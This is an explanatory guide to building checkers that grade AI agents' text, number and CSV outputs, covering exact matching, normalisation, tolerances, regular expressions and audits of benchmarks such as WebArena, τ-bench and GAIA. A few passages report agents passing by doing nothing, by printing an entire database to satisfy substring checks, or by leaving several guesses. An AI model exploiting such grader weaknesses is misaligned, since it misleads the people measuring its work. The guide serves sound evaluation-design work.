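# How to grade the text, numbers and CSV files that AI agents produce: exact matching and tolerant programmatic checks

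## What a checker does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as reading a file or web page or running code, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes the task or gives up. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave an agent the tasks of a wealth manager's assistant, such as fetching a client's records from a document store, adding up figures, saving a report in the right folder and messaging a colleague. The deliverable is the answer, message or file that the agent leaves for grading.

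A checker is a program that compares the deliverable with what the task required and returns pass, fail or a score. Researchers also call it a grader, a verifier or an evaluator. It depends on a specification, which is the task text's instructions about the content, format and location of the output. It usually also depends on a reference, which is the correct result. Some checkers store the reference, while others recompute it. For example, Milsom's checker for a year-end tax summary adds up the columns in the client's source files for income, gains and dividends and compares the sums with the agent's report.

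The checker grades the agent's work, not the agent's account of it. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes checkers automatically and follows the same rule, on the grounds that a message is the evidence an agent can fake most easily. When the message and the database disagree, its checkers go by the database.

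People could do all this grading, and for some work they should, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model used to decide whether a deliverable meets a requirement, can handle free-form work, but it costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same file. Code is fast and cheap, and it returns the same verdict every time. A developer who doubts a verdict can also read the line that produced it and run it again. Anthropic recommends code wherever it will do the job. The main weakness on its list is that code is brittle and rejects valid work that differs from the expected pattern.

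### One tax summary, five submissions

Take an invented task. An agent has a client's records for the year and must save a tax summary as a CSV file, a plain-text table in which each line is a row and commas separate the cells. The reference is a header and four rows, with amounts in pounds:

```
Item,Amount
Income,61400.00
Gains,14350.00
Dividends,8500.00
Total,84250.00
```

Suppose the task text asks for these four figures but doesn't specify the row order or how to write an amount. Five agents each submit a file.

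- The exact copy matches the reference byte for byte.
- The reordered file has the same four rows, with Total at the top.
- The pound-sign file has the same values as a person might write them, "£84,250" and not 84250.00. Quotation marks around each amount stop the comma from splitting the cell.
- The incomplete file comes from an agent that overlooked a £500 dividend. It has Dividends 8000.00 and Total 83750.00.
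- The misnamed file has the right values in every row, but the agent saved it as `summary_final.csv` and the checker looks for `tax_summary.csv`.

Two very simple checkers can grade them. The first is byte equality, the strictest kind of exact match. An exact match is any comparison that passes only if two values are identical. The second is a file-exists check, which passes if there is a file at the expected path, whatever is in it.

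| Submission | Correct? | Byte equality | File exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Reordered file | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Pound-sign file | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Incomplete file | No | Fail | Pass |
| Misnamed file | Depends on what the task text said about the name | Fail | Fail |

A false negative is a correct deliverable that the checker rejects. Byte equality produces two, the reordered file and the pound-sign file. A false positive is a wrong deliverable that the checker accepts, such as the incomplete file that passes the file-exists check. The misnamed file is a separate kind of problem. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which sorts agents' failed runs by cause, labels right content in the wrong place separately from right content in the wrong shape.

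"Positive" here means a pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, follows the same convention. But in *CP-Agent* (2026), which concerns programming contests, "positive" means a fail, so a "false positive" is a correct program that fails a faulty test. When comparing error figures from two papers, it helps to check which convention each one follows.

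Both errors are common, and they survive careful review. Zhang and colleagues describe how both occurred in SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks that checks an agent's fix by running tests on it. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in the cleaned-up version came from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

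False negatives are hard to notice because they look like failures of the agent. Byte equality correctly rejects the incomplete file, but it also returns "fail" for the pound-sign file, and a developer who sees only the results can't tell the two cases apart. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers for its own set of programming tasks. Twenty-four of them rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one of the 28 cases, the team had first attributed the discrepancy to the model. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grading penalised "96.12" because the reference was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after a researcher at the company fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools. The grading accounted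 for only part of the increase, but the 42% score alone would not have shown that it was a factor.

A false positive is even less likely to be noticed, since people seldom open a file that passed. Milsom found checkers in an existing workplace benchmark that gave credit just because a file existed, or because a keyword appeared somewhere in the record of the agent's actions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The tasks it passed ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the checker counts an untouched database as success.

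### Why loosening a comparison usually swaps one error for the other

The obvious fix for byte equality is to accept files that are close to the reference. For example, a checker could count the single-character edits needed to turn the submitted file into the reference, and pass the file if the count is below some limit. Raising the limit can only add files to the set that passes. Each added file that is correct removes a false negative, and each one that is wrong adds a false positive.

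Allowing a limited number of edits works poorly for the tax summary. The incomplete file, which is missing a dividend, is three edits away from the reference, with one digit different in Dividends and two in Total. The pound-sign file is correct but at least sixteen edits away, because each of its four amounts has gained a pound sign, a comma and two quotation marks. Any limit that accepts the pound-sign file therefore also accepts the incomplete one.

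Substring matching is a more common way to loosen a text comparison. It passes if the reference text appears anywhere in the deliverable, so a search for 8500.00 succeeds on a file that contains 18500.00. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, prevents this by matching only whole words and numbers, so "10" doesn't match "100". It is harder to stop an agent from passing by including everything. Zhu and colleagues found that in about 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent can pass by printing the entire database, because the database contains the right answer.

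Using an LLM judge to compare answers tends to shift errors in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and LLM judges mostly by accepting wrong ones. In one study they cite, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The judge was worse on both counts, so a looser checker that works on a different principle can accept more wrong answers without rejecting fewer correct ones.

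WebArena, a widely used benchmark for web-browsing agents, makes both errors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that its matching rules, together with an LLM judge whose accuracy nobody had tested, inflate agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. One reason is that substring matching ignores whatever else the agent wrote. The benchmark also rejects correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 WebArena runs recorded as failures and judged that five had satisfied the task. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. The sample is small, and reviewing only failures cannot reveal false positives. Still, the two studies together suggest that neither stricter nor looser text matching would have fixed the benchmark.

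### Comparing values instead of characters

A better repair is to change what the checker measures, so that it compares the values in the table instead of the characters in the file. If the checker looks up each row by its item name, the order of the rows stops mattering. If it also reads "£84,250" as the number 84250, the amounts in the pound-sign file match the reference exactly, while the incomplete file differs by £500 in two rows. With a limit of one penny, the checker then passes the reordered file and the pound-sign file and fails the incomplete one, which reduces both kinds of error. No limit on character edits could separate the files this way.

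Checkers do most of this work with three tools. Normalisation rewrites both values in a common form before the checker compares them, for example by removing currency signs and thousands separators. A tolerance is the largest numeric difference that still passes. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as a penny, and a relative tolerance is a share of the reference value. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes the permitted strings, and it is anchored if it must match the whole string. An anchored regex for "digits, a point, two digits" accepts 84250.00 and rejects £84,250. It also accepts 83750.00, because it tests the form of an amount and not its value.

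Milsom's tax checker uses all three. It strips currency signs and commas, compares totals within a tolerance of one millionth, ignores row order, and then applies a regex for two decimal places because the task text asked for that format. The pound-sign file would rightly fail the regex check, although it is correct in the invented task, which doesn't specify a format.

Larger benchmarks offer some evidence that this approach works. *WebArena Verified* reworks all 812 WebArena tasks, replacing substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of the data. The documentation from the software company ServiceNow calls this "data type-aware exact match", meaning that the value must be right but can be written in different ways. False negatives fell by about 11% for the one agent tested, though only part of that drop came from the new comparisons, because the team also rewrote ambiguous instructions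 and repaired faulty checks. *TimeWarp* has separate functions for text, numbers and lists (ordered or unordered), which cover 229 of its 231 goals. Their verdicts agreed with an LLM judge's 99.87% of the time, which is reassuring, although both graders could be wrong about the same answer.

A checker that compares values rather than text can still get the details wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker for mathematical answers as a program that extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it, and points out that each step can go wrong. Xin tested four such checkers on correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. For one of the checkers, spaces and punctuation, rather than hard algebra, accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after a correct fraction was enough to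 turn a pass into a fail.

A different checker in the same audit had the opposite fault. It allowed a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so the permitted error grew with the reference number. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. On the tax summary's total of £84,250, the same setting would accept an error of £8. Milsom's general rules for numbers allow tolerances of up to 1%, which is £842.50 on that total. The tax checker is far stricter, but a checker that applied 1% and compared only the Total row would pass the file that is missing a dividend.

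## Deciding which parts of the format are requirements

Normalisation, tolerances and patterns let a checker ignore almost any difference between two files or treat it as an error, so a developer has to decide which differences matter before writing any comparison code. A practical way is to list every property of the expected output, such as its location, file name, column names, units, decimals, rounding, row order and wording, and mark each one as required or free. Every required property has to appear in the task text.

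For the tax summary, suppose the developer writes this:

> Save a tax summary for this client as `tax_summary.csv` in the client's folder. Use the columns Item and Amount, with one row each for Income, Gains, Dividends and Total. Give the amounts in pounds, accurate to the penny.

| Property | Status | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and file name | Required, stated | Looks for `tax_summary.csv` in the client's folder |
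| Column names | Required, stated | Looks for Item and Amount |
| Row names | Required, stated | Looks for the four names |
| Unit | Required, stated | Fails amounts in pence or in thousands of pounds |
| Accuracy | Required, stated | Fails amounts that are off by more than a penny |
| When to round | Free | Accepts rounding before or after adding up |
| Currency signs, thousands separators, final zeros | Free | Removes them before comparing |
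| Row order | Free | Finds each row by its name |
| Wording of the agent's closing message | Free | Ignores it |

Under this text, the misnamed file fails because the agent saved it as `summary_final.csv` instead of `tax_summary.csv`. If the text had specified only "a CSV file", the same file would have been correct, and a checker that required the name `tax_summary.csv` would have produced a false negative. The reordered file and the pound-sign file are correct under the text as written.

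Whether a formatting property is a requirement depends on how the file will be used. If an accounting program has to import the summary and can't read "£84,250", then plain numbers are a requirement. The developer should add that to the task text, after which it is fair to fail the file with the pound sign.

### Being strict only about what the task text states

The table follows the rule that a checker may reject a deliverable for its format only if the task text states the requirement. Anthropic writes, "Everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description." Its example comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

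Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger found that hidden assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Zhu and colleagues cite this finding, and their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of criteria for sound benchmarks, therefore includes an item on stating the required answer format in the task description.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, call the problem "answer format ambiguity", which covers missing or vague requirements about structure, units, precision or the scope of the task. They graded its severity from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that changes which runs pass). In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, they found tasks that require a decimal number without specifying how many significant digits to give. Another task requires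 the colour of a line in a plot, and its checker accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue" and the hex code for a matching colour. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents fixed the bug described in the task but failed because they hadn't guessed a directory name.

The rule needs some interpretation, because no task text can list every requirement. Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a piece of work. Two accountants would both reject a tax summary with two contradictory Total rows, even though the task text doesn't mention duplicates. They might well disagree about whether a "tax summary" should include the tax owed, so the task text has to specify that. It doesn't need to mention checks against cheating, such as a check for invented figures, because correct work should never fail them.

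Stating a requirement doesn't help if the checker enforces a different one. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that asked agents to reach a certain score when the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction were penalised and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

A task's author can easily miss unstated requirements, because they already know what the checker expects. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that the task is solvable. But if the author writes it, the solution will probably meet the unstated requirements too. Giving the task text to someone who hasn't seen the checker reveals more. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* also recommends reading failed runs to see whether a task is really difficult or its instructions and tests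 need work.

Mohl and colleagues tried to automate that reading with two language models. Of the runs in which human reviewers saw a clear format ambiguity, one model flagged an estimated 25% and the other an estimated 45%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share to 61%, with a wide margin of error. A scan like this takes little effort and can find problems, but a clean result is weak evidence that a task has none.

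### How WebArena-Verified specifies its answers

WebArena-Verified, the audited release of WebArena, is a large-scale example of this work. The original benchmark accepted a plain sentence as an answer. The team led by ServiceNow replaced its substring matching and LLM judging with type-aware comparisons. These work only if the checker can find each value, so the team also wrote format specifications into the tasks.

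ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives Task 107 as an example. The agent works in the administration site of an online shop, and the task begins, "Get the monthly count of successful orders from May to December 2022." It then asks for a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. The developers store this format request separately and insert it into a template so they can reuse it for other date ranges, but the agent sees a single instruction in ordinary English.

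The specification fixes the names of the fields but not how to write a month. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows the grading of Task 108, which uses the same template for January to May 2023. The agent had mixed its styles, with "Jan" and "Feb" followed by "March". The checker converted each entry before comparing it with the reference:

```
Agent's entry:     {"month": "Jan", "count": 12}
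After conversion:  {"month": "january", "count": 12.0}
Reference:         {"month": "january", "count": 12.0}
```

The results file keeps all three versions, so a developer who suspects a faulty conversion can compare them. A format specification can't remove every ambiguity, though. Task 107 doesn't define a "successful" order, so the agent still has to work out which orders to count.

Sometimes the specification also changes the question. Task 10 was to find the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. According to ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, agents interpreted "full address" in different ways. One gave the street, town, county, state and postcode of Buffalo's airport in a sentence. The new version requires a name, a state and a zip code, which a program can easily compare. But it leaves out the street and town, so it no longer requires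 a full address. The sentence about Buffalo would have been wrong in any format, because the structured answer in the documentation lists two airports.

In every answer, the agent must also declare what kind of task it performed (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page) and whether it succeeded. ServiceNow added these fields partly to prevent false positives. Under the original checks, an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data could pass. An agent can now fail by returning the right data under the wrong label, but the rule permits this because the benchmark openly requires the declaration. ServiceNow also argues that current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, the structured text format it uses for answers.

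WebArena-Verified breaks the rule in one respect. When a task requires changing something on a website, the checker searches a log of network traffic for the request a browser would send. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent system that works through the websites' programming interfaces (APIs) instead. Baya can publish the forum post a task requires, but the expected browser request never appears in the log, so the checker doesn't count the task as a success. To grade Baya fairly, its developers kept WebArena-Verified's rewritten task texts but used WebArena's older checks of the outcome.

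By using the log, ServiceNow lets anyone re-grade an old run without restarting the websites and keeps the checks working when a page's layout changes. But if using a browser is a condition for passing, it should be stated in the instructions. Terminal-Bench's guide recommends avoiding the problem by testing outcomes and allowing alternative correct solutions.

### What rephrasing a question costs

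Some questions are so open that a program can't check the answers, however precisely the format is specified. One WebArena task asked "What are the main criticisms of this product?" and required the agent to extract the relevant sentences. Two careful readers could correctly choose different sentences. ServiceNow replaced the question with "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product," so that a program can compare the agent's list with the correct one.

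The two questions measure different skills. To answer the original, an agent had to read the reviews, decide which complaints were important and notice criticism even in a four-star review. The new version requires it to filter reviews by rating and copy their titles, which it can do without reading the reviews. ServiceNow describes the change as a shift from subjective summarisation to objective retrieval, and says it dropped the LLM judge for stability and reproducibility.

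This is a reasonable trade for a benchmark about operating websites, since much of what it tests is finding the right page and reading data from it. A company that wants an agent to summarise customer complaints would do better to keep the open question and pay for a human or LLM judge. It could also look for a checkable question that still requires reading the reviews, such as how many complain about battery life. But people may disagree about borderline reviews, and an agent can guess the answer if the number is small.

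*WebArena Verified* reports an 11% drop in false negatives, but some of that drop may have come from the rephrased questions being easier to grade rather than from a better checker.

### Is breaking a stated format a real failure?

The rule allows a checker to enforce a stated format, but doesn't settle whether it should. Zhu and colleagues take the strict view. They point out that users often specify a format, and call an agent's failure to follow it "a true failure". The agent could have followed the instruction, and the user may depend on it. For example, a person who asks for `tax_summary.csv` may have a script that opens a file of that name, and the script will stop if the agent chose another one.

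The argument against strictness is that an agent that calculated all four amounts correctly but used the wrong file name gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. That score is misleading for someone choosing an agent to do tax calculations, since renaming a file takes seconds. Anthropic similarly argues for partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

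There is some evidence that instruction-following has a large effect on scores. Mohl and colleagues cite an analysis for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The analysis found that many failures involved a violated instruction. The instructions were of all kinds, not only about format, but the finding suggests that a low score on a strictly graded benchmark may reflect carelessness with instructions as much as a lack of the skill that the benchmark is named for.

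The right view depends on what the score is for. A company that will feed the files into other software needs to know how many are usable as delivered, while a researcher studying whether agents can calculate tax needs to know how many have the right numbers. Reporting content and format separately serves both. The misnamed file would pass on content and fail on format, and it would still fail overall because the task text gave the name.

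To do this, the checker has to find and read files that break the format, for example by opening any CSV file in the client's folder. That takes more code and can make it unclear which file to grade. If the folder holds both a draft and a final version, the checker needs a rule for choosing between them. Without one, an agent could pass the content check by leaving several guesses.

WebArena-Verified only partly separates wrong answers from formatting mistakes. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* distinguishes a "failure", in which the answer doesn't match the reference, from an "error", in which the checker couldn't complete the comparison, for instance because the answer file was malformed. Both score zero. The labels help a developer find the problem, but an "error" doesn't show whether the values in a malformed file were right.

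### How often format alone causes a failure

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for failed runs in which only the format was wrong. They used saved output from five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They could rerun the benchmark's own grading code on that output for 97 of the tasks.

The researchers first sorted the checks that can force a score to zero into three types. Critical checks cover the deliverable, such as a required file, a correct value or any constraint that the prompt states. Process checks enforce a rule about the method, for example that a script must call a particular simulation program. Administrative checks cover packaging that the task text never asked for. When an agent writes the right values to `result.csv` but the grader expects `results.csv`, the filename check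 is critical if the prompt specified `results.csv` and administrative otherwise. When a run failed several checks, the researchers classified the failure by the most serious one.

A failed run could count as correct work in the wrong format, which the study calls an "upgrade", only if the decisive check was administrative, the prompt had not demanded the format, the values matched the reference, and the agent had not made a proven false claim of success. The benchmark had recorded 216 failures across the five agents on the 97 tasks. None qualified, because every candidate also had wrong values. The result was the same for three newer agents on the same tasks and for five agents on Terminal-Bench.

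This is good evidence that agents on these two benchmarks weren't losing points over unstated packaging alone. It doesn't apply to every benchmark, since Mohl and colleagues found correct answers in CORE-Bench that failed for that reason. It also can't settle the debate about stated formats, because the researchers counted a stated format as critical. An agent with perfect figures but a file name different from the one stated could never have qualified for an upgrade. A language model also did the sorting. Its three votes were unanimous for 94.1% of the 1,078 checks, which shows consistency, but the researchers hadn't yet compared its labels with human ones.

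When Sediqin and colleagues ran the grader again, 36 of the 102 recorded passes came out as failures, while only eight of the 216 recorded failures came out as passes. Each of the five agents had between two and nine passes that became failures. On Terminal-Bench, 16 recorded passes became failures and no recorded failure became a pass.

These reversals don't prove that all 36 deliverables were wrong. The same grading code produced both verdicts, so a difference between the original environment and the offline one could explain some of the reversals. Random variation in the re-grading can't explain them, because five repeats on the same output always gave the same verdict. A benchmark that reviewed only its failed runs for format problems would have missed most of these disagreements.

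## Comparing text: exact, normalised, substring and pattern matching

After deciding which parts of the format are requirements, a developer must choose how strictly to compare the text. Suppose the agent that wrote the tax summary must also leave a one-line note, and the reference is "Net worth: £84,250.00". The checker could require exactly those 21 characters, or it could search the note for "84,250.00" and ignore everything else. Normalised equality, lists of accepted variants, regular expressions and similarity scores fall between these two in strictness.

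### Exact equality

If the reference is right, only a lucky guess can pass an exact-equality check undeservedly. But the check also produces false negatives, because a correct note fails if it has an extra full stop, a double space or a line break at the end.

Exact matching works well when every character matters, as in a file name, an account number or a password. In Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, agents must recover a secret string called a flag, and the grader compares the whole string with the correct one. Zhu and colleagues gave Cybench full marks for answer matching, because the task descriptions give the required format and a flag is too complex to guess.

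A function or setting labelled "exact" may still ignore some differences. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a `match()` function with an "exact" setting that requires the whole output to equal the reference, but by default it still ignores case and white space. LangChain, a software library for building agents, has an *ExactMatchStringEvaluator* with optional switches for ignoring case, punctuation and even numbers. If it ignores numbers, "Net worth: £83,750.00" would match the reference, since the two notes differ only in their digits.

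### Normalised equality

Normalised equality requires two texts to be identical after normalisation. Each normalisation step removes a harmless difference, but most can also remove one that matters.

| Step | Harmless difference it removes | Real difference it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | "Income" and "income" | "MW" (megawatts) and "mW" (milliwatts) |
| Deleting all white space | "sea gull" and "seagull" | "1 12" and "11 2" |
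| Deleting punctuation | "St. Louis" and "St Louis" | "v1.12" and "v11.2" |
| Unicode form NFC | Two ways of storing "é" | Almost none |
| Unicode form NFKC | Non-breaking and ordinary spaces | "10²" and "102" |
| Turning dashes into hyphens | "2025–26" and "2025-26" | A dash used as a bullet before a 5, and minus 5 |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows some characters to be stored in more than one way. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen, but a program treats them as different text until NFC normalisation merges the letter and the accent.

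NFKC goes further and replaces many special characters with plainer ones. This helps when an agent copies a non-breaking space from a web page, because it looks like an ordinary space but makes an equality check fail. But NFKC also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. Neither form changes an en dash or a minus sign into a hyphen, so a checker needs a separate rule for those.

Gentler versions of these steps are often enough. For example, replacing each run of white space with a single space fixes double spaces and line breaks without joining separate numbers. A developer can also test for collisions in advance by normalising some plausible wrong answers and checking whether any then match the reference.

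### How GAIA compares strings

GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants with questions that mostly have short answers. If the reference answer is a number, the scorer compares the two answers as numbers. If the reference contains a comma or a semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. Otherwise, the scorer removes all white space and punctuation from both answers, lower-cases them and requires the results to be equal.

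This is what happens if the reference is "C++" and the agent answers "C":

```
                       Reference   Answer
Original text          C++         C
White space removed    C++         C
Lower-cased            c++         c
Punctuation deleted    c           c        -> Pass
```

C and C++ are different programming languages, so this is a false positive. "C#", a third language, would pass too.

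The string branch also produces false negatives. It removes only the punctuation marks in Python's built-in list, which is limited to ASCII characters, so it deletes the hyphen from "1939-1945" but leaves the en dash in "1939–1945", and the two don't match. "Saint Petersburg" doesn't match "St. Petersburg", and a full sentence containing the right answer also fails. Zhu and colleagues note that GAIA's task descriptions specify the answer format, so an agent can avoid many of these failures by following instructions.

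The scorer treats items in lists differently. It splits both texts at commas and semicolons, requires the same number of items and compares them position by position. It removes white space from each text item and lower-cases it but keeps the punctuation, so "C, Java" correctly fails against "C++, Java".

Keeping the punctuation can make correct answers fail. "C++, Java." fails because of the full stop, although "Java." passes when the reference is "Java". Splitting at commas can also make correct answers fail. If the reference is "apples, pears, plums", then "apples, pears, and plums" fails because its last item becomes "andplums". A place name such as "Paris, Texas" counts as a list of two items, so "Paris Texas" fails. "Java, C++" fails against "C++, Java" even if the question didn't ask for a particular order.

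### Lists of accepted variants

Some equivalent answers differ too much for normalisation to match them. A developer can list them, for example "St. Petersburg" and "Saint Petersburg", and pass the deliverable if it matches any entry. WebArena's `must_include` string check supports alternatives joined by "OR", according to the documentation of OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, which runs WebArena's original grading code.

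A list of accepted answers rejects any correct variant that its author didn't think of. CORE-Bench's checker, for example, accepted "blue" but not the hex code for a matching colour. A list also accepts wrong answers when an entry is too broad. If "Washington" is listed as a variant of "Washington, D.C.", an agent that meant the state also passes.

Reading failed runs is a good way to find variants missing from the list of accepted answers. But if the developer reads only one agent's failures, the list will fit the way that agent writes its answers, and other agents will keep failing for correct answers written differently. It is fairer to read failures from several agents and re-grade all the agents after each change to the list.

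### Regular expressions

A regex is useful when the form of the text is fixed but its content varies. Suppose the task text asks for a single line in the form "Net worth: £1,234.56". In Python, this pattern describes it:

```
Net worth: £([0-9]{1,3}(?:,[0-9]{3})*\.[0-9]{2})
```

After the pound sign, the pattern requires one to three digits, then any number of groups made of a comma and three digits, then a decimal point and two digits. The outer brackets capture the amount so the checker can use it later. The backslash before the dot is needed because a plain dot in a regex matches almost any character.

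The pattern is safe only if it has to match the whole note, which Python's `re.fullmatch` enforces. The table compares `re.fullmatch` with three variations. "No anchors" searches for the pattern anywhere in the note. "Unescaped dot" uses `re.fullmatch` but leaves out the backslash before the dot. The last column uses a search with `^` before the pattern and `$` after it, which many developers use to mark the start and end of the text.

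| Note | `re.fullmatch` | No anchors | Unescaped dot | `^` and `$` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth: £84,250.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Net worth: £84,250.00 million | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Net worth: £84250 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Net worth: £84,250.00, then a newline | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Net worth: £83,750.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Without anchors, the checker accepts a valid amount even when the word "million" follows it. Python's `re.match` has the same problem because it anchors the pattern only at the start of the text.

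The unescaped dot matches any character, so in 84250 it matches the 2 between 84 and 50. The note therefore passes even though it has neither the comma nor the pence that the pattern was meant to require.

The newline causes different results because `$` in Python also matches just before a newline at the end of the text. `re.fullmatch` is stricter and rejects the text, which would usually be a false negative, since many programs add a newline when they save a file. It is best to remove one final newline before using `re.fullmatch`. Python's multi-line mode is riskier because `^` and `$` then match at the start and end of every line, so a note with one valid line and a contradictory second line would pass.

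All four versions accept the last note, which has the right form and the wrong amount, so the checker still has to capture the number and compare it with the reference:

```python
import re
from decimal import Decimal

PATTERN = r"Net worth: £([0-9]{1,3}(?:,[0-9]{3})*\.[0-9]{2})"

def check_note(text):
    found = re.fullmatch(PATTERN, text.removesuffix("\n"))
    if found is None:
        return False
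    amount = Decimal(found.group(1).replace(",", ""))
    return amount == Decimal("84250.00")
```

Inspect's `pattern()` function similarly extracts an answer with a regex and compares the captured text with the reference, according to the UK AISI.

The code above rejects a note with a non-breaking space after the colon, so it should normalise spaces before matching. It also rejects any negative amount, which would be a problem if the developer reused it for a client in debt.

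### Similarity scores

A similarity score is a percentage based on how many single-character edits separate two texts, and the checker passes any output that scores above a cut-off. One common formula divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1.

The percentage has the same weakness as the edit limit for the tax summary. The wrong answer "Net worth: £83,750.00" is two edits away from the 21-character reference and scores about 90%, while "Net worth: £84250", which has the right amount, is four edits away and scores about 81%. Longer texts make this worse, because one wrong digit in a 1,000-character report lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

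Counting character edits is a poor measure where a small change can alter the meaning, as in most numbers, dates and names. It is more useful for tasks such as transcribing a scanned page, where the number of wrong characters measures quality. A checker can also use text similarity to guess that a row labelled "Dividend" is meant to be "Dividends", as long as it then compares the amounts separately.

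### Substring search

Substring search allows any amount of extra text, which makes it convenient for agents that answer in sentences. Inspect's `includes()` function does this and ignores case by default. A search for "84,250.00" accepts "The client's net worth is £84,250.00", but it also accepts "The client's net worth is not £84,250.00". Rejecting every answer that contains "not" could reject correct answers, such as one that adds that the figure does not include a pension.

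Under the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from Zhu and colleagues, any checker that matches text should allow for equivalent wording and redundant words. A checker that uses substring matching should also handle negation, not pass an agent that lists every possible answer, and use a reference complex enough to prevent guessing. WebArena and τ-bench both passed the items on equivalent wording and redundant words but failed the other three.

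Those points don't guarantee that a benchmark grades correctly in practice. WebArena gets the checklist's point for handling equivalent wording because it expects answers in a standard format, but according to a case study in the same paper, its exact matching cannot handle alternative expressions.

#### Listing every answer in τ-bench

τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected state, and in some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text. Zhu and colleagues report that allowing agents to list every possible answer overestimates performance by 40%. That figure comes from a "spamming" agent that outputs all the data and scored 40% on the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

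However, most of the 40% has nothing to do with text matching, because the do-nothing agent already scores 38% on the same tasks. Printing all the data adds only two percentage points. On the retail tasks, the spamming agent scores 9.6%, 3.6 points more than the do-nothing agent's 6.0%. The substring check is a weakness, but a much smaller one than the 40% suggests. Agents that don't deliberately exploit it may gain less.

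Some required texts are very easy to hit. One example in the paper is "4", which an agent could include by chance.

#### Which WebArena check accepted "45 + 8 minutes"

The 1.4 to 5.2% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues report for WebArena includes errors from both substring matching and the benchmark's LLM judge, which accepts an empty reply as correct on tasks whose reference is "N/A".

The best-known example is a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and WebArena marked it correct. Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, opens the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* with this case.

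Both the paper and Kang's post attribute the error to the LLM judge that WebArena uses for its `fuzzy_match` check. A substring search for "63" would have correctly rejected the agent's answer, which doesn't contain that number.

The paper contradicts itself about whether that judge had been validated. In its main findings, it criticises WebArena for using the judge without validating it, but in its detailed score sheet it gives WebArena a point because an appendix to the original WebArena paper reports the judge's accuracy.

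#### Leaving less room for extra text

Most substring failures happen because the agent can write other text around the answer. A specification can prevent this by requiring the answer alone, on its own line or in a named field. The checker can then compare the whole field, so negations and lists of guesses fail without any special rules. *WebArena Verified*, for example, replaced substring matching with structured answers.

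*ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks for agents, uses an LLM judge for 90 of them, on the grounds that string checks are often too brittle for arbitrary text. The judge still makes mistakes, and it agreed with a consensus of human graders on 89.9% of the sampled decisions.

### When a check is repeatable but wrong

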